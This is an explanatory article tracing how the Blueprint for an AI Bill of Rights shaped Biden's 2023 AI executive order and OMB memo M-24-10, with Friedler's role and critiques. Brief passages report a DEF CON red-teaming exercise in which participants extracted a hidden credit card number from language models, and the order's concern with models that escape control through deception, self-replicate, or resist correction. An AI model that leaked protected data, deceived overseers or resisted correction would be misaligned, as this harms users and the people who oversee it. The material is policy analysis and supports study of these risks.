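# Sorelle Friedler on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the federal AI rules that followed it

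## Friedler, the Blueprint and how the White House makes rules for federal AI

The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights is a white paper that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published on 4 October 2022. It sets out five principles for protecting people from harm by automated systems, with practices for meeting each one. It has no legal force, but many of its practices became binding on federal agencies in March 2024 through memo M-24-10 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which issues instructions to agencies on the president's behalf. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist, helped write the Blueprint and has since traced what became of it under two presidents, mostly in co-written articles.

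Friedler has taught at Haverford College in Pennsylvania since 2012 and has been a full professor there since 2024. Before joining OSTP, Friedler worked for two years as a software engineer at Google and then researched fairness in machine learning. A 2015 paper concerned disparate impact, the legal theory that a practice can be discriminatory because of its unequal effects, without proof of intent. Friedler was OSTP's Assistant Director for Data and Democracy from July 2021 to December 2022, according to Friedler's curriculum vitae (2025). Friedler was the first person to hold that title, as Haverford announced in *Sorelle Friedler Joins White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*, and worked in a new team under the sociologist Alondra Nelson. Friedler spent the second half of 2023 at the research institute Data & Society and since October 2024 has also been a nonresident senior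 fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

The fullest account of the Blueprint's influence is *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025), a law review article that Friedler wrote with Andrew Selbst, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles. Its author note lists Friedler as one of the Blueprint's authors and as a contributor to M-24-10. The note dates both roles to Friedler's years at OSTP, which ended fifteen months before OMB issued the memo, so Friedler presumably contributed to early work on it. Friedler is therefore well informed but also has a stake in the claim that the Blueprint shaped federal policy. Much of the argument rests on comparing published texts, which any reader can also do, but judgements about how much the Blueprint mattered deserve more caution.

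### What the Blueprint contains

Each of the five principles comes with cases of the harm it is meant to prevent. The examples below are from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022).

1. Safe and effective systems. Developers should test a system before they release it and monitor it afterwards. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted a model for predicting sepsis; an independent study found that it performed worse than its designer claimed and wearied staff with false alarms.
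2. Algorithmic discrimination protections. Systems should not disfavour people because of race, sex, disability or other protected traits. A hiring tool that had learned from a company's mostly male workforce marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain".
3. Data privacy. People should have a say over data about them, and organisations should collect only what they need. A public housing authority put facial recognition cameras at the entrances to its buildings, and video of residents and passers-by went to the local police.
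4. Notice and explanation. People should know when an automated system affects them, and how. An older client with disabilities lost home care funded by Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The client's lawyer could not find out why until a witness in court mentioned that the state had adopted a new eligibility algorithm.
5. Human alternatives, consideration, and fallback. People should be able to opt out where appropriate, and to reach a person who can fix a mistake. Colorado required applicants for unemployment benefits to verify their identity with a smartphone and had no human option readily available, so many people could not get benefits.

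OSTP deliberately included cases like the smartphone check, which is hardly artificial intelligence. It reasoned that definitions of AI go out of date and that simple tools can do as much damage as sophisticated ones. It therefore set a two-part test, under which a system must be automated and must be one that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources and services. "Automated system" includes almost any use of computation to make or inform decisions, collect data or interact with people, and excludes only background infrastructure such as web hosting and data storage. The second part of the test narrows the scope more than the first. Rights include voting, free speech and privacy; opportunities include education, housing, credit and jobs; critical services include healthcare and government benefits. The test applies to both companies and governments,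 so the Blueprint is far broader than the later OMB memos, which cover only federal agencies.

The definition of algorithmic discrimination is also broad. It covers "unjustified different treatment or impacts", so a system can fall short of the second principle even if nobody meant it to discriminate. OSTP added that such discrimination may break the law, depending on the circumstances, which means it wanted protection even against some disparities that the law might allow.

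About forty pages of the Blueprint are a technical companion. For each principle, OSTP explained the problem, listed what people should expect of automated systems, and described laws or business practices that already did something similar. OSTP said developers should test a system, including its human operators, under conditions as close as possible to real use. They should then compare the results with those of the existing procedure, which may be a human one, and be prepared not to deploy the system. To guard against discrimination, they should measure results for each demographic group and look for proxies, meaning data that correlate with a trait such as race closely enough to stand in for it. They should compare several models, choose the one with the least adverse impact, and record a justification for continuing to use a system that still treats groups unequally.

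Some of the expectations would be hard to meet. In high-stakes settings such as criminal justice, OSTP wanted only models whose full behaviour someone can explain in advance, which would rule out a good deal of modern machine learning. When a human reviewer overrules a system, the organisation should apply the correction to every component and reverse the effects of the wrong decision.

A disclaimer on the Blueprint's second page states that the document is "non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy", and that it creates no right a person could enforce in court. The disclaimer also lets law enforcement withhold notice to protect sources and methods, and leaves defence and national security to their own rules. The allowance for law enforcement fits poorly with the Blueprint's own evidence, because several of its examples of harm come from policing. In one, an algorithm repeatedly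 sent officers back to neighbourhoods they already patrolled, a feedback loop that Friedler and four co-authors had analysed in a 2018 paper. The principles themselves also leave organisations considerable discretion, asking them to offer an opt-out "where appropriate" and publish their assessments "whenever possible".

OSTP's staff expected people to use the document voluntarily. In their launch post, *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer (2022) suggested that project managers use the document as a checklist, policymakers write it into law, and parents take its questions to school administrators. They also wrote that the work had to begin with the government's own policies and practices, and called the federal actions announced that day "only a down payment".

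### Where the principles came from

Before publishing the Blueprint, OSTP spent a year consulting the public through six panel discussions, listening sessions and a formal request for information. But the ideas were older, and Friedler and Selbst put the turning point in 2014, when several groups began to examine the harms of what was then called big data. A coalition of civil rights organisations published principles that asked for fairness, personal control of information and protection from inaccurate data. President Obama's OSTP warned in a report that data analytics could undercut long-standing civil rights protections in areas such as housing, credit and employment. Researchers held the first meeting on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning at a computer science conference.

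These circles overlapped. David Robinson and Harlan Yu, who then ran the technology policy nonprofit Upturn, were technical advisers on the civil rights principles and also spoke at the research meeting. The transcript of *Unpacking the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), a Brookings Institution event held eight years later, on 5 December, lists Yu among the participants and Friedler as the opening speaker.

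Evidence of harm accumulated in between. The best known is a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which found racial bias in the errors of a tool that courts used to assess defendants before trial. Companies and governments also adopted statements of principle. IBM, Google and Microsoft issued theirs in 2017 and 2018, more than forty countries signed up to a set from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development in 2019, and the Pentagon and the US intelligence agencies issued theirs in 2020. Friedler and Selbst cite a 2019 survey of 84 such documents by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena. Transparency, fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility and privacy each appeared in more than half of them.

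Friedler and Selbst roughly match those five themes to the Blueprint's five principles. Four of the pairs are easy to accept, but the fifth, responsibility with human alternatives and fallback, is a stretch, since a company can take full responsibility for a system without giving anyone a person to appeal to. It seems more likely that OSTP added that principle than that it inherited it.

The history also partly describes Friedler and Selbst's own earlier work, though only the footnotes show this. Friedler was among the researchers who in 2016 proposed principles for accountable algorithms and an accompanying "social impact statement", and Selbst wrote one of the early calls for algorithmic impact assessments. Other authors might have started the history elsewhere. OSTP itself pointed to an older, related set of principles, the Fair Information Practice Principles, which derive from a 1973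 federal advisory report on computerised records and underlie privacy laws in many countries.

### White papers, orders, memos and statutes

Firmer wording would not have made the Blueprint binding, because OSTP's job, since Congress set it up in 1976, has been to advise the president and coordinate science policy. Friedler and Selbst describe OMB as the office that carries out the president's policies for the internal operations of government, with separate arms for budget, management and legislative review. The management arm regularly sends agencies memos on how to buy and use technology, and agencies have to follow them.

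Four kinds of document matter here, and they differ in whom they bind and what it takes to undo them.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| White paper, such as the Blueprint | A White House office | Nobody | Officials can simply ignore it |
| Executive order | The president | Federal agencies, within existing law | Any later president can revoke it |
| OMB memo, such as M-24-10 | OMB | The agencies it covers | OMB can withdraw or replace it |
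| Statute | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Everyone it names, including OMB | Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down |

An executive order is therefore stronger than a white paper, but it does not necessarily last longer. President Biden's order on AI of October 2023, EO 14110, lasted less than fifteen months before President Trump revoked it. A memo can outlast the order behind it if a statute also requires OMB to issue guidance. M-24-10 had both an order and a statute behind it, because Congress had asked for such a memo years before Biden did.

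### One order and two statutes

The first of the older sources is Executive Order 13960, which Trump signed on 3 December 2020, near the end of his first term. Its text in the Federal Register (2020) sets out nine principles for federal agencies. Agencies must keep their AI within the law and the nation's values, look for uses whose benefits clearly outweigh the risks, and make sure a system works accurately on the kind of task it was trained for. They must protect it against attack, understand its results well enough, give named people clear responsibility for it, and test it regularly. They must also tell Congress and the public about it where practicable, and be accountable for enforcing the safeguards. As Friedler and Selbst point out, equity is not on the list, although the explanation of the first principle mentions civil rights.

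Trump's order also required each agency to compile an AI use case inventory, a list of its current and planned uses of AI, update it every year and, as far as practicable, make it public. If a use was inconsistent with the order, the agency had 120 days to plan how to fix or retire it. This was an early, weaker version of the comply-or-stop rule in the later memos, since agencies only had to "strive" to carry out their plans, as resources allowed. The order exempted the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, AI inside common commercial products such as word processors, and research and development. Like the Blueprint, it created no rights that the public could enforce in court.

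The order lacked detail. For example, it required agencies to test their AI regularly against the nine principles without specifying what a test should involve or what result would count as failure. Trump left that to OMB, which had 180 days to publish a roadmap for the guidance it planned to write.

In the AI in Government Act of 2020, Congress also required OMB to issue a guidance memo, with public input, and to address bias and "any unintended consequences" of the government's use of AI. Two years later OMB still had not issued the memo, and Congress repeated the instruction in the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, adding that OMB should take account of the principles in Executive Order 13960.

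Friedler and Selbst argue that this second statute "hardened" Trump's order, which neither Biden nor Trump has rescinded. That may slightly overstate the statute's effect on the nine principles. The statutory text, as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, requires the director of OMB to "consider" them when writing the guidance, alongside the recommendations of a national commission on AI and the views of several federal bodies. A director could consider the principles and still give them little weight. The inventories are more secure because the 2022 statute requires agencies to keep them, so the duty would survive even if a president revoked the order that created it.

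## The October 2023 executive order and the draft OMB memo

President Biden signed EO 14110 on 30 October 2023, just over a year after OSTP published the Blueprint. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covered subjects ranging from biological weapons to robocalls. In its opening principles, Biden listed the Blueprint among the steps on equity and civil rights that the administration would build on. Section 10.1(b) partly put that promise into practice.

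The section gave OMB 150 days to issue guidance for federal agencies, including minimum practices for any government use of AI that affects people's rights or safety. Biden named six practices "derived from" the Blueprint and the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published in January 2023:

- consulting the public
- assessing the quality of data
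- assessing and reducing disparate impacts and algorithmic discrimination
- giving notice that AI is in use
- monitoring and evaluating AI continuously once it is in use
- giving people human consideration and a remedy when a decision made with AI goes against them

Nothing on the list corresponds to the Blueprint's third principle, data privacy, which Biden addressed elsewhere in the order. Friedler and Selbst read the section as an instruction to make many of the Blueprint's provisions binding. The instruction was looser than their reading suggests, because OMB had to include the six practices only "where appropriate". OMB's draft memo is better evidence of the Blueprint's influence.

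### The draft memo

OMB published a 26-page draft on 1 November, two days after the order. Friedler and Selbst infer from the short gap that the work was already under way. More direct evidence comes from May 2023, when the White House promised in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023) to release a draft for public comment that summer. Friedler's contribution must have come even earlier.

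In *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, OMB's director, Shalanda Young (2023), proposed safeguards for two categories of AI. Safety-impacting AI was AI that could meaningfully affect human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. Rights-impacting AI was AI whose output served as a basis for decisions that significantly affected civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical services, the same three areas that defined the Blueprint's scope. Young also listed uses that agencies should presume to be rights-impacting, including facial matching by law enforcement, asylum decisions, tenant screening, hiring, medical diagnosis and eligibility for benefits. Each agency would appoint a Chief AI Officer, who could decide that a particular system was not rights-impacting.

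Before using AI in either category, an agency would have to write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, risks and data. It would test the system in conditions close to real use and have someone outside the development team review the results. Afterwards it would keep monitoring the system, with a human review at least once a year, and train the people operating it. For rights-impacting AI the agency would also have to:

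- look for significant disparities in performance between demographic groups
- consult the people affected
- notify individuals when AI meaningfully influenced a decision about them
- hear appeals
- let people opt out in favour of a human where practicable

Opt-outs and real-world testing are in the Blueprint but not among Biden's six practices, so OMB borrowed more than the order obliged it to.

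Agencies had until 1 August 2024 to comply or stop using the AI. They could ask OMB for more time, and a Chief AI Officer could waive a practice if following it would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

Besides applying only to federal agencies, the draft covered a much narrower range of systems than the Blueprint. OSTP had written about automated systems of almost any kind, whereas Young excluded software that only follows rules written by people. A crude benefits formula could therefore do serious harm and still fall outside the memo. OMB received 208 written submissions on the draft, and some commenters asked it to cover automated decision systems explicitly. In its response the following March, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), OMB declined because it wanted to keep the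 definition of AI in the statute that required the memo.

### What Friedler, Haven and Chen welcomed

On 16 November, the Brookings Institution published a detailed response by Friedler, Haven and Chen (2023), *How the AI Executive Order and OMB memo introduce accountability*. Janet Haven was executive director of Data & Society, Brian J. Chen was its policy director, and Friedler was then a fellow there. On the whole, they approved of the policy, which was built partly on Friedler's own work.

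Their main reason was that both documents imposed duties. That summer the White House had relied on voluntary commitments from AI companies, but Biden was now telling agencies to enforce civil rights law against algorithmic discrimination and requiring developers of the most powerful models to report to the government. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include large technology platforms, objected to the order, calling it an "AI red-tape wish list", according to Marketplace's *Biden's executive order aims to limit the harms of AI* (2023).

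Friedler and colleagues particularly liked the lists of presumed uses. If agencies first had to assess the risk of every system, officials could spend months deciding whether the safeguards applied. With a list, they could start with the safeguards and make exceptions later. The Center for American Progress (2023), a left-leaning think tank, also praised the lists and definitions, though other commenters told OMB that the definitions were broad enough to cover innocuous uses.

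They also stressed the duty to stop using AI that lacked the minimum practices. An agency would have to ask whether AI suited the task, and drop it if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks. One commenter doubted that OMB had the power to order agencies to stop. OMB replied that the two AI statutes and its older authority over federal information technology together gave it that power. When others asked it to tie agencies' budgets to compliance, OMB would not commit in advance to any such penalty. The duty was binding, but the draft did not settle what would happen to an agency that ignored it.

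Friedler and colleagues expected the memo to matter outside government too. The minimum practices applied to AI that agencies bought as well as AI they built, so vendors that wanted federal customers would have reason to test their products to the same standard. In November 2023 this was still a forecast, because the draft only made recommendations on procurement and OMB had yet to write the rules for contracts. The effect on workers was more immediate, because the practices would cover AI used in hiring, pay and performance management by the federal government, the country's largest employer. The duty to consult affected groups would also give federal unions a say.

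### What they found missing

Several of Friedler and colleagues' criticisms concerned which AI systems the rules covered. The order exempted AI used as part of a national security system and left it to separate guidance, and they thought many applications could fall under this exemption. Commenters on the draft memo worried that it could also include law enforcement and immigration systems with only a slight security purpose. OMB replied that the order required the exemption and that federal law limits what an agency can classify as a national security system.

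Biden did not ban anything outright either. The article's example of a missed opportunity was police use of affective computing, which tries to read people's emotions. The draft memo presumed emotion detection to be rights-impacting, so federal agencies could use it if they followed the minimum practices. Companies also did not have to report the energy and water their largest AI systems consume.

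The order's most important omission may have been federal grants. It set rules for agencies and contractors but attached no conditions to the federal money that cities and states receive. Three of the Blueprint's cases involved state or local bodies running programmes that depend partly on that money: the cameras in public housing, the Medicaid algorithm and the smartphone check for unemployment benefits. A federal agency could comply fully with the memo without preventing any of them.

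Friedler and colleagues were also unsure whether the public could check compliance. The main tool for this was the AI use case inventory, but journalists and researchers had found that agencies left known systems off their lists and did not have to report the results of bias tests. Under the draft, agencies would report more detail from 2024, but OMB would settle the reporting instructions later.

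Friedler and colleagues most sharply criticized the order's treatment of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, to reach private companies without a new statute. The testing and reporting provisions therefore dealt with dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks and left out many of the public's other concerns, such as degrading stereotypes. They preferred the draft memo's approach, which applied the same safeguards to generative AI as to any other kind.

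They also objected that the order relied only on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. A month earlier, *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* (Friedler, Singh and colleagues, 2023) had described a public exercise at the DEF CON security conference, where more than 2,200 people attacked eight language models. One of the 21 challenges was to extract a hidden credit card number, which participants did more than a thousand times. It was easy to tell whether they had succeeded, but fairness is much harder to judge this way, and a fixed list of challenges cannot uncover failures that nobody has thought of. The brief therefore recommended combining red-teaming with impact assessments, outside audits and public consultation. David Brumley, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, made a related point in Axios' *What Biden's plan to rely on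 ethical hacking for AI safety leaves out* (2023), urging companies and policymakers to examine the algorithms and data behind a model rather than its outputs.

The criticism is fair about companies' test results, although Biden also told NIST to develop guidance on evaluating and auditing AI more generally. If anything, the Brookings article overstated the order's requirements by saying that companies had to carry out red-teaming. Section 4.2 only required them to report the results of relevant tests.

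### The dispute over model-size thresholds

The reporting duty applied to what Biden called dual-use foundation models, meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Nobody can be sure what a model will do before it exists, so the order used a measurable stand-in, the amount of computation used in training, or "training compute". This is counted in arithmetic operations, such as multiplying two numbers. A developer had to report if training took more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters that could perform 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report. At its theoretical maximum speed, such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days.

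Friedler and colleagues wrote that these thresholds had "little substantive justification" and might miss dangerous systems as the technology changed. They added that the definitions seemed to have been "copied wholesale" from a policy document by OpenAI and other authors. They did not name the document, but it was probably *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper whose authors included OpenAI staff. The figure of 10²⁶ does appear there, but only as an example of one simple approach, followed by a warning that the approach has "significant downsides".

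Defenders of such thresholds would use training compute to decide who has to report, not to measure how dangerous a model is, which they leave to testing. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued that developers had been getting more capable models from ever larger training runs, so training compute could help regulators identify models of potential concern. Developers also plan their use of computation carefully, so a regulator can know before training starts whether a model will cross the threshold, and small developers can know that theirs will not. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) concedes that training compute is "only a very imperfect proxy for risk" but defends it as easy to measure.

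That answers part of the objection, but the rest concerns efficiency. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that better data and better designs let developers build equally capable models with less computation. A fixed computation threshold therefore covers fewer and fewer of the models it was meant to cover. The order allowed for this by making its figures provisional and directing the Secretary of Commerce to replace them and update the replacements regularly.

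Supporters of thresholds disagree about whether they should fall or rise over time. *Frontier AI Regulation* suggests lowering the threshold as algorithms improve, to keep catching models of the same ability. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that it will rise, so that only a few leading systems face scrutiny. The European Union set a threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵, and attached heavier duties to it. Friedler and colleagues therefore seem right that the order's exact number was hard to justify, although the case for having some threshold is stronger. The order's threshold of 10²⁶ also had little practical effect, since no known model had crossed it when *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* appeared in February 2025, a month after the order was revoked.

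### Current harms and the risk of extinction

Friedler and colleagues praised both documents because they "focus on current harms and not existential risk", which made them useful to politicians dealing with constituents' everyday concerns. Their list of the public's fears about generative AI included "the overblown notion that it will end humanity as we know it", but they gave no argument for calling it overblown.

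Their description fits the draft memo better than the order. Biden's order defined dual-use foundation models to include those that could escape human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". Until NIST published its guidance, companies also had to report any tests they had run for a model's ability to replicate itself. People worried about extinction had been asking governments to take these possibilities seriously.

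In May 2023 hundreds of researchers, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a short statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The argument is that a system more capable than its overseers could pursue aims they never intended and resist being corrected. If so, regulators must act before the harm appears, whereas with a biased hiring tool they can act afterwards. Some experts took both concerns seriously. Rumman Chowdhury (2023), whose organisation had helped run the DEF CON exercise, told a House committee that AI systems were already infringing civil and human rights and that this needed immediate attention, but that safety assurance should also cover future risks.

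OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since made the concern part of company policy by publishing frameworks for managing severe risks from their most capable models. This does not make extinction likely, but it does mean that calling the concern "overblown" requires an argument.

### Who would carry it out, and for how long

The order and the draft together came to well over a hundred pages of tasks, and Friedler and colleagues asked who would do the work. They worried that agencies would treat the Chief AI Officer as a purely technical post, when much of the job called for lawyers, social scientists and people who knew the agency's field. They also underestimated how long agencies had to appoint these officers, because they counted the sixty days from the order, when the deadline ran from the final memo.

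An executive order cannot create an agency or give regulators new powers over companies, and, as the article noted, the next president can undo it. Friedler and her colleagues wanted Congress to write the protections into law, using the draft memo's definitions and procedures as a guide, and to fill the "huge gaps" in the regulation of companies. Until it did, they wrote, the rules would depend on "the priorities of future administrations". Congress had not passed such a law when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

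## M-24-10: how the Blueprint's practices became binding on agencies

OMB issued the final memo, M-24-10, on 28 March 2024. It kept the draft's two categories and most of its practices but gave agencies four more months, until 1 December 2024, to comply. For each system, officials had to work out whether the memo covered it, whether it fell into either category, which practices applied, and whether they had grounds for an exception.

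### Which systems the memo covered

M-24-10 applied to AI that an agency built, bought or used, whether new or existing. The definition of AI came from a 2019 defence statute and covered any system that learns from data. Young, who signed the memo as OMB's director, kept the draft's exclusion for software that only follows human-written rules, but specified that no system was too simple to count as AI. That mattered because some consequential government systems are basic. Friedler and Selbst cite the Care Assessment Needs score, which the Department of Veterans Affairs uses to sort patients by risk. It relies on logistic regression, a standard statistical method much older than the current interest in AI.

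The memo also covered independent regulators, which Biden's order had not. It left out national security systems, most research, and AI that an agency was examining only because the provider was under investigation. Intelligence agencies did not have to follow the minimum practices. The Defense Department did, but it did not have to list its uses of AI individually.

The rules still did not cover federal grants, which had seemed the most serious gap in the executive order. Young only encouraged agencies to consider the minimum practices when setting criteria for grants. *One Bad NOFO?* (2025), a study of the notices in which agencies invite grant applications, found few AI-specific restrictions on recipients.

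AI now counted as rights-impacting only if its output was "a principal basis" for a decision or action about a specific person or organisation. In the draft, the output only had to be a basis for the decision. The definition of safety-impacting AI used the same "principal basis" test but also covered AI whose output directly produced an action.

An appendix listed fourteen groups of uses that OMB presumed to be safety-impacting and fourteen that it presumed to be rights-impacting. The safety list included controlling dams and nuclear reactors and deciding whether to summon an ambulance. The rights list included gunshot detection, police monitoring of social media, detection of student cheating and child custody recommendations. Both lists included medical diagnosis. An agency's Chief AI Officer could decide that a listed system did not meet the definition, but only after a documented risk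 assessment of that system. The officer could not delegate the decision and had to report it to OMB within 30 days.

The lists and the definitions used different tests. OMB presumed a listed use was covered if the AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome, but the officer could remove it by showing that the output was not a principal basis for the decision. The memo did not define "principal". An algorithm's fraud warning may well influence a caseworker who also reads the rest of the file, but two agencies could reasonably disagree about whether it was a principal basis for the caseworker's decision.

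### What agencies had to do

Nine practices applied to both categories, among them the draft's impact assessment, real-world testing and independent review. The assessment had to record where the data came from and whether they were representative enough for the purpose. Vendors often keep their code and data secret, so OMB allowed agencies to test systems indirectly. An agency could query the system and study its outputs, or give the vendor test data and get the results back.

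Once the system was running, the annual review had to include a new real-world test. Operators' training had to address automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. The agency also had to identify any decisions that the AI was not allowed to make without further human oversight. It had to describe the system in plain language in its AI use case inventory.

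Six more practices applied only to rights-impacting AI. One required agencies to check whether other data could act as proxies for race or another protected trait, and to reduce disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or "harmful bias", or that decreased equity. The duty to reduce disparities went beyond existing law, but OMB's explicit duty to stop using a discriminatory system covered only discrimination against legally protected groups. The other five covered consultation, monitoring for discrimination, notice, appeals and opt-outs.

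Some of these protections were limited. Agencies now had to notify individuals about a decision only when it went against them. They also did not have to offer an opt-out from AI used solely to detect fraud or investigate crime. Someone whom an algorithm flagged for benefit fraud could therefore seek human review afterwards but could not insist that a person do the screening.

An agency's Chief AI Officer could waive a practice on the same two grounds as in the draft. A waiver had no fixed end date, but the agency had to certify every year that it was still valid and publish a summary of the reasons. Only OMB could extend the deadline for complying. Agencies had to apply by 15 October 2024, explain why they could not comply in time and describe how they would limit the risks meanwhile. An extension could last up to a year, and OMB would not renew it.

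An agency with neither a waiver nor an extension had to stop using a non-compliant system on 1 December and could resume only once the system complied. The memo created no rights for the public, so a person whose benefits an agency cut off using a non-compliant system had no claim under it. Enforcement depended on OMB and the agencies' own officers. In September 2024 OMB issued a separate memo on contracts, M-24-18, which required agencies to make sure the AI they bought met M-24-10's requirements.

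### The wording OMB took from the Blueprint

Friedler and Selbst argue that OMB drew most heavily on the Blueprint, rather than on NIST's framework or the nine principles in Trump's 2020 order. Their evidence is mainly a comparison of the texts.

The three areas that define rights-impacting AI (civil rights, equal opportunities and access to critical services) appear in the Blueprint in the same order, with many of the same examples. Under civil rights, both documents mention voting, "excessive punishment" and "unlawful surveillance". OMB added human autonomy and insurance, and limited the third area to government resources and services.

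Friedler and Selbst also compare the two passages on testing. In both, testing "should follow domain-specific best practices, when available", and the conditions should "mirror as closely as possible" those of real use. Both also allow for a system to fail its tests and go unused. But OMB dropped the Blueprint's standard that a system perform at least as well as the people already doing the job. The impact assessment only partly made up for this, by requiring agencies that could not measure the benefits to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives.

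The Blueprint and M-24-10 are just as similar in their passages on human review. Both provide for "timely human consideration" through a "fallback and escalation system" for people who want to "appeal or contest" a system's effects on them. Two teams working independently would probably not have used all three phrases.

OMB sorted the practices by category of AI rather than by principle, so the Blueprint's five principles appear in different parts of the memo.

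| Blueprint principle | Both categories | Rights-impacting AI only |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and effective systems | Impact assessment, real-world testing, independent review, monitoring | Public consultation |
| Algorithmic discrimination protections | Attention to underserved communities in the impact assessment | Tests for disparities, mitigation, monitoring for discrimination |
| Data privacy | No dedicated practice | No dedicated practice |
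| Notice and explanation | Public notice and a plain-language inventory entry | Individual notice of adverse decisions |
| Human alternatives, consideration, and fallback | Human oversight and fail-safes | Human review, appeals and opt-outs |

M-24-10 omitted most of the fourth principle's guidance on explanation, including OSTP's call for fully explainable models in high-stakes settings. Young required agencies only to meet their existing duties to explain, and noted that exact explanations may not be technically feasible.

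Friedler and Selbst contrast the Blueprint and M-24-10 with NIST's framework, which "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Each organisation decides which risks matter and how much risk to accept, so one with a high tolerance could follow the framework and do very little. OSTP and OMB instead named the effects on people that called for protection.

### How much the Blueprint explains

The shared wording shows that OMB almost certainly borrowed from the Blueprint, but it is less clear how different the memo would have been without it. Congress had already required OMB to write guidance that addressed bias, and the 2020 statute also mentioned civil rights and civil liberties, so some safeguards against discrimination were likely in any case. The Blueprint most plausibly supplied the detail, such as how to test a system and what an appeal should involve.

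Because Friedler was involved in both documents, the matching sentences may show only that some of the same people reused language they already had. The Blueprint would still be the source of the wording, but the match would be weaker evidence that it persuaded anyone outside the group that wrote it. In the section on minimum practices, Young recommends the Blueprint only as one of several optional sources of further practices, alongside NIST's framework.

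The memo also applied the Blueprint's categories to fewer systems, because the "principal basis" test could exclude AI that had a real but secondary influence on a decision. Friedler and Selbst acknowledge this difference but still consider the Blueprint's influence on the memo clear. That is fair if they mean the wording and structure of the rules, not how many people the rules protected.

Data privacy is the largest omission. M-24-10 mentions privacy in several places, including the definition of rights-impacting AI, but Young excluded problems that arise with any software. Friedler and Selbst also cite anecdotal evidence that some officials thought the Privacy Act of 1974, which governs how federal agencies handle personal records, was already sufficient. This made new privacy rules hard to justify internally. They suggest that another reason may be that OMB has a separate privacy office,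 while the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer led the work on the memo. Friedler's time in the White House gives their account some weight.

### The memo as an intermediate instrument

Friedler and Selbst think the memo also matters as an example of a kind of document that scholars rarely study. They call it an intermediate instrument because it turns general principles into requirements that many agencies can carry out. A principle such as fairness is too general for officials to act on directly, but OMB could not write separate rules for every use of AI. Those uses vary widely. The Department of the Interior uses AI to detect invasive bullfrogs, while Veterans Affairs uses it to estimate which patients are at risk of suicide.

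An intermediate instrument is therefore meant to make agencies apply the principles consistently while letting each one adapt them to its own work. For consistency, OMB set common definitions and minimum practices and required every agency to have a Chief AI Officer. It left most judgements about individual systems to the agencies, partly because its single technical office could not supervise thousands of uses and partly because a health agency knows more about medical AI than OMB does. As a result, the requirements are mostly procedural. OMB could check whether an agency had tested a system for disparities, but it did not set a single maximum disparity for all systems.

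Canada's federal government instead has officials fill in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, about a system's purpose, capabilities and risks. The answers produce a score. Steps to reduce the risks lower the score, but written explanations do not affect it. The score places the system in one of four levels, and higher levels have stricter requirements for peer review, notice and human oversight. An assistant deputy minister can approve systems at the two lowest levels, but the third level requires approval from the head of the department, and the fourth requires approval from the Treasury Board, OMB's Canadian counterpart.

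A score lets a strength in one area offset a weakness in another. Under M-24-10, better testing could not make up for a missing appeals process, at least without a waiver. Canada also publishes the completed questionnaires, so outsiders can see how officials rated a system. Friedler and Selbst suggest that the Canadian approach may be simpler to complete, which could make officials more willing to use it, but somewhat less consistent. They do not say which approach is better.

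They go further and claim that such instruments "must exist" wherever general principles apply to many bodies. The government's history supports a weaker claim. Agencies had Trump's nine principles for more than three years before OMB issued M-24-10, and some, including the Treasury and NASA, wrote their own plans for following them. The government could manage without a common instrument, but each agency had to work out for itself what the principles required.

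A drawback of deferring to agencies is that careless ones get as much discretion as careful ones. The Electronic Privacy Information Center welcomed M-24-10's "tangible requirements", but its *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans* criticised the agencies' plans for meeting them.

### The 2024 inventories

The 2024 inventories were the first real evidence of how agencies used this discretion. In *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) count 62 fields of requested information in the 2024 file, up from 10 in the 2023 file.

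Published totals differ because some agencies reported late. On 17 December 2024, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) listed 1,757 uses from 37 agencies, 227 of them rights- or safety-impacting. Friedler and Selbst (2025) gave these figures in *5 points of bipartisan agreement on how to regulate AI*. The totals exclude the Department of Justice, which had not yet submitted its inventory. By 23 January 2025, OMB's updated inventory (2025) listed 2,133 uses from 41 agencies, 351 of them rights- or safety-impacting. The law review article's "more than two thousand" reflects this later count.

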